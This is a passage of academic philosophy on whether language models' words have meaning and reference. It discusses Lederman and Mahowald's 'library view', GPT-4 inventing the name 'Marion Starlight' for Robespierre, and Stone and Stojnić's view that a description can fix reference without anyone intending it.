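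Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think the library view can explain this. They imagine a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps new, but it is meaningful because the program copied the name from one place and the sentence structure from another. If a program that prints single words at random happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word still refers or means what it usually does, but together the words don't form a meaningful sentence. Language models are more like the first program, since they reliably turn text that people can understand into more text that people can understand.

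Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are not really sensitive to whether text is understandable. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same parameters as one trained on English. This is true, but a photocopier would also make the same copies of both communities' books, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meanings. Twin Earth would also lead us to expect that identical models could produce the same words with different meanings.

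New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have borrowed its reference. In a second version of the task, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and describes it using names it has given to parts of the picture, which did not exist until the model drew them.

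Someone who holds the library view could say that the reference still comes from people's intentions, but by some other route. Lederman and Mahowald consider four such routes.

| Whose intentions? | Why Lederman and Mahowald are not satisfied |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in training | A model without this training could probably do the task well enough too |
| The developers | One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
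| The user | A program that sends random prompts might send this one by chance |
| The reader | If frogs croaked something like "rain" before wet weather, people could learn from it, but the croak would not be a word |

They consider the reader's intentions the most promising of the four, but think more work is needed to explain why a model's new names have meanings when the frog's croak doesn't.

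If the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, the problem disappears. On Kripke's account, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a certain thing, and the model could have done the same. Lederman and Mahowald think that an interpretationist already has some reason to credit models with such attitudes. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu probably teaches, does research and reads French. We can easily predict this by supposing that the model believes what it was told, but we could hardly predict it by working through the model's parameters. They conclude that new names should make us somewhat more confident that models have attitudes. They do not think this shows that models are conscious or particularly intelligent, since on many views fish have beliefs and desires too.

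Stone and Stojnić deny that an intention is needed to fix what a new name refers to. Suppose a friend playing the same game writes the same description of Marion Starlight, but he has muddled his history and was trying to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the French Revolution. Stone and Stojnić say that his text is still about Robespierre, because the description fits Robespierre. Similarly, if he draws a cockerel and a frog and writes, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", then Ted is the cockerel, even if he meant Ted to be the frog.

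Some will disagree about the muddled friend, since one could also say that he made false statements about Barras. Even if Stone and Stojnić are right about him, he did intend to name *somebody*. Their example shows that his intention did not determine whom he named, but it doesn't show that a name could refer without any intention to name someone. Still, they have found a way for a name to refer that Lederman and Mahowald's four replies leave out. The model borrowed all the words in its description of Marion Starlight, and if the rules of English can attach a new name to whoever fits a description, the name can refer to Robespierre without depending on the intentions of the model or anyone else. This makes the case for attitudes weaker than it first appears.

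More questions could strengthen or weaken the case that the model meant Robespierre by "Marion Starlight". An experimenter could ask it what Starlight did for a living before the Revolution and which town he came from. If the model had connected the name with Robespierre, it should answer that he was a lawyer from Arras, although neither fact was in the description of Starlight. Supposing that it meant Robespierre would then let us predict answers that the description alone would not. But if the model went on to say that Starlight was stabbed in his bath, as Jean-Paul Marat was, it would be hard to say that it meant any particular person.
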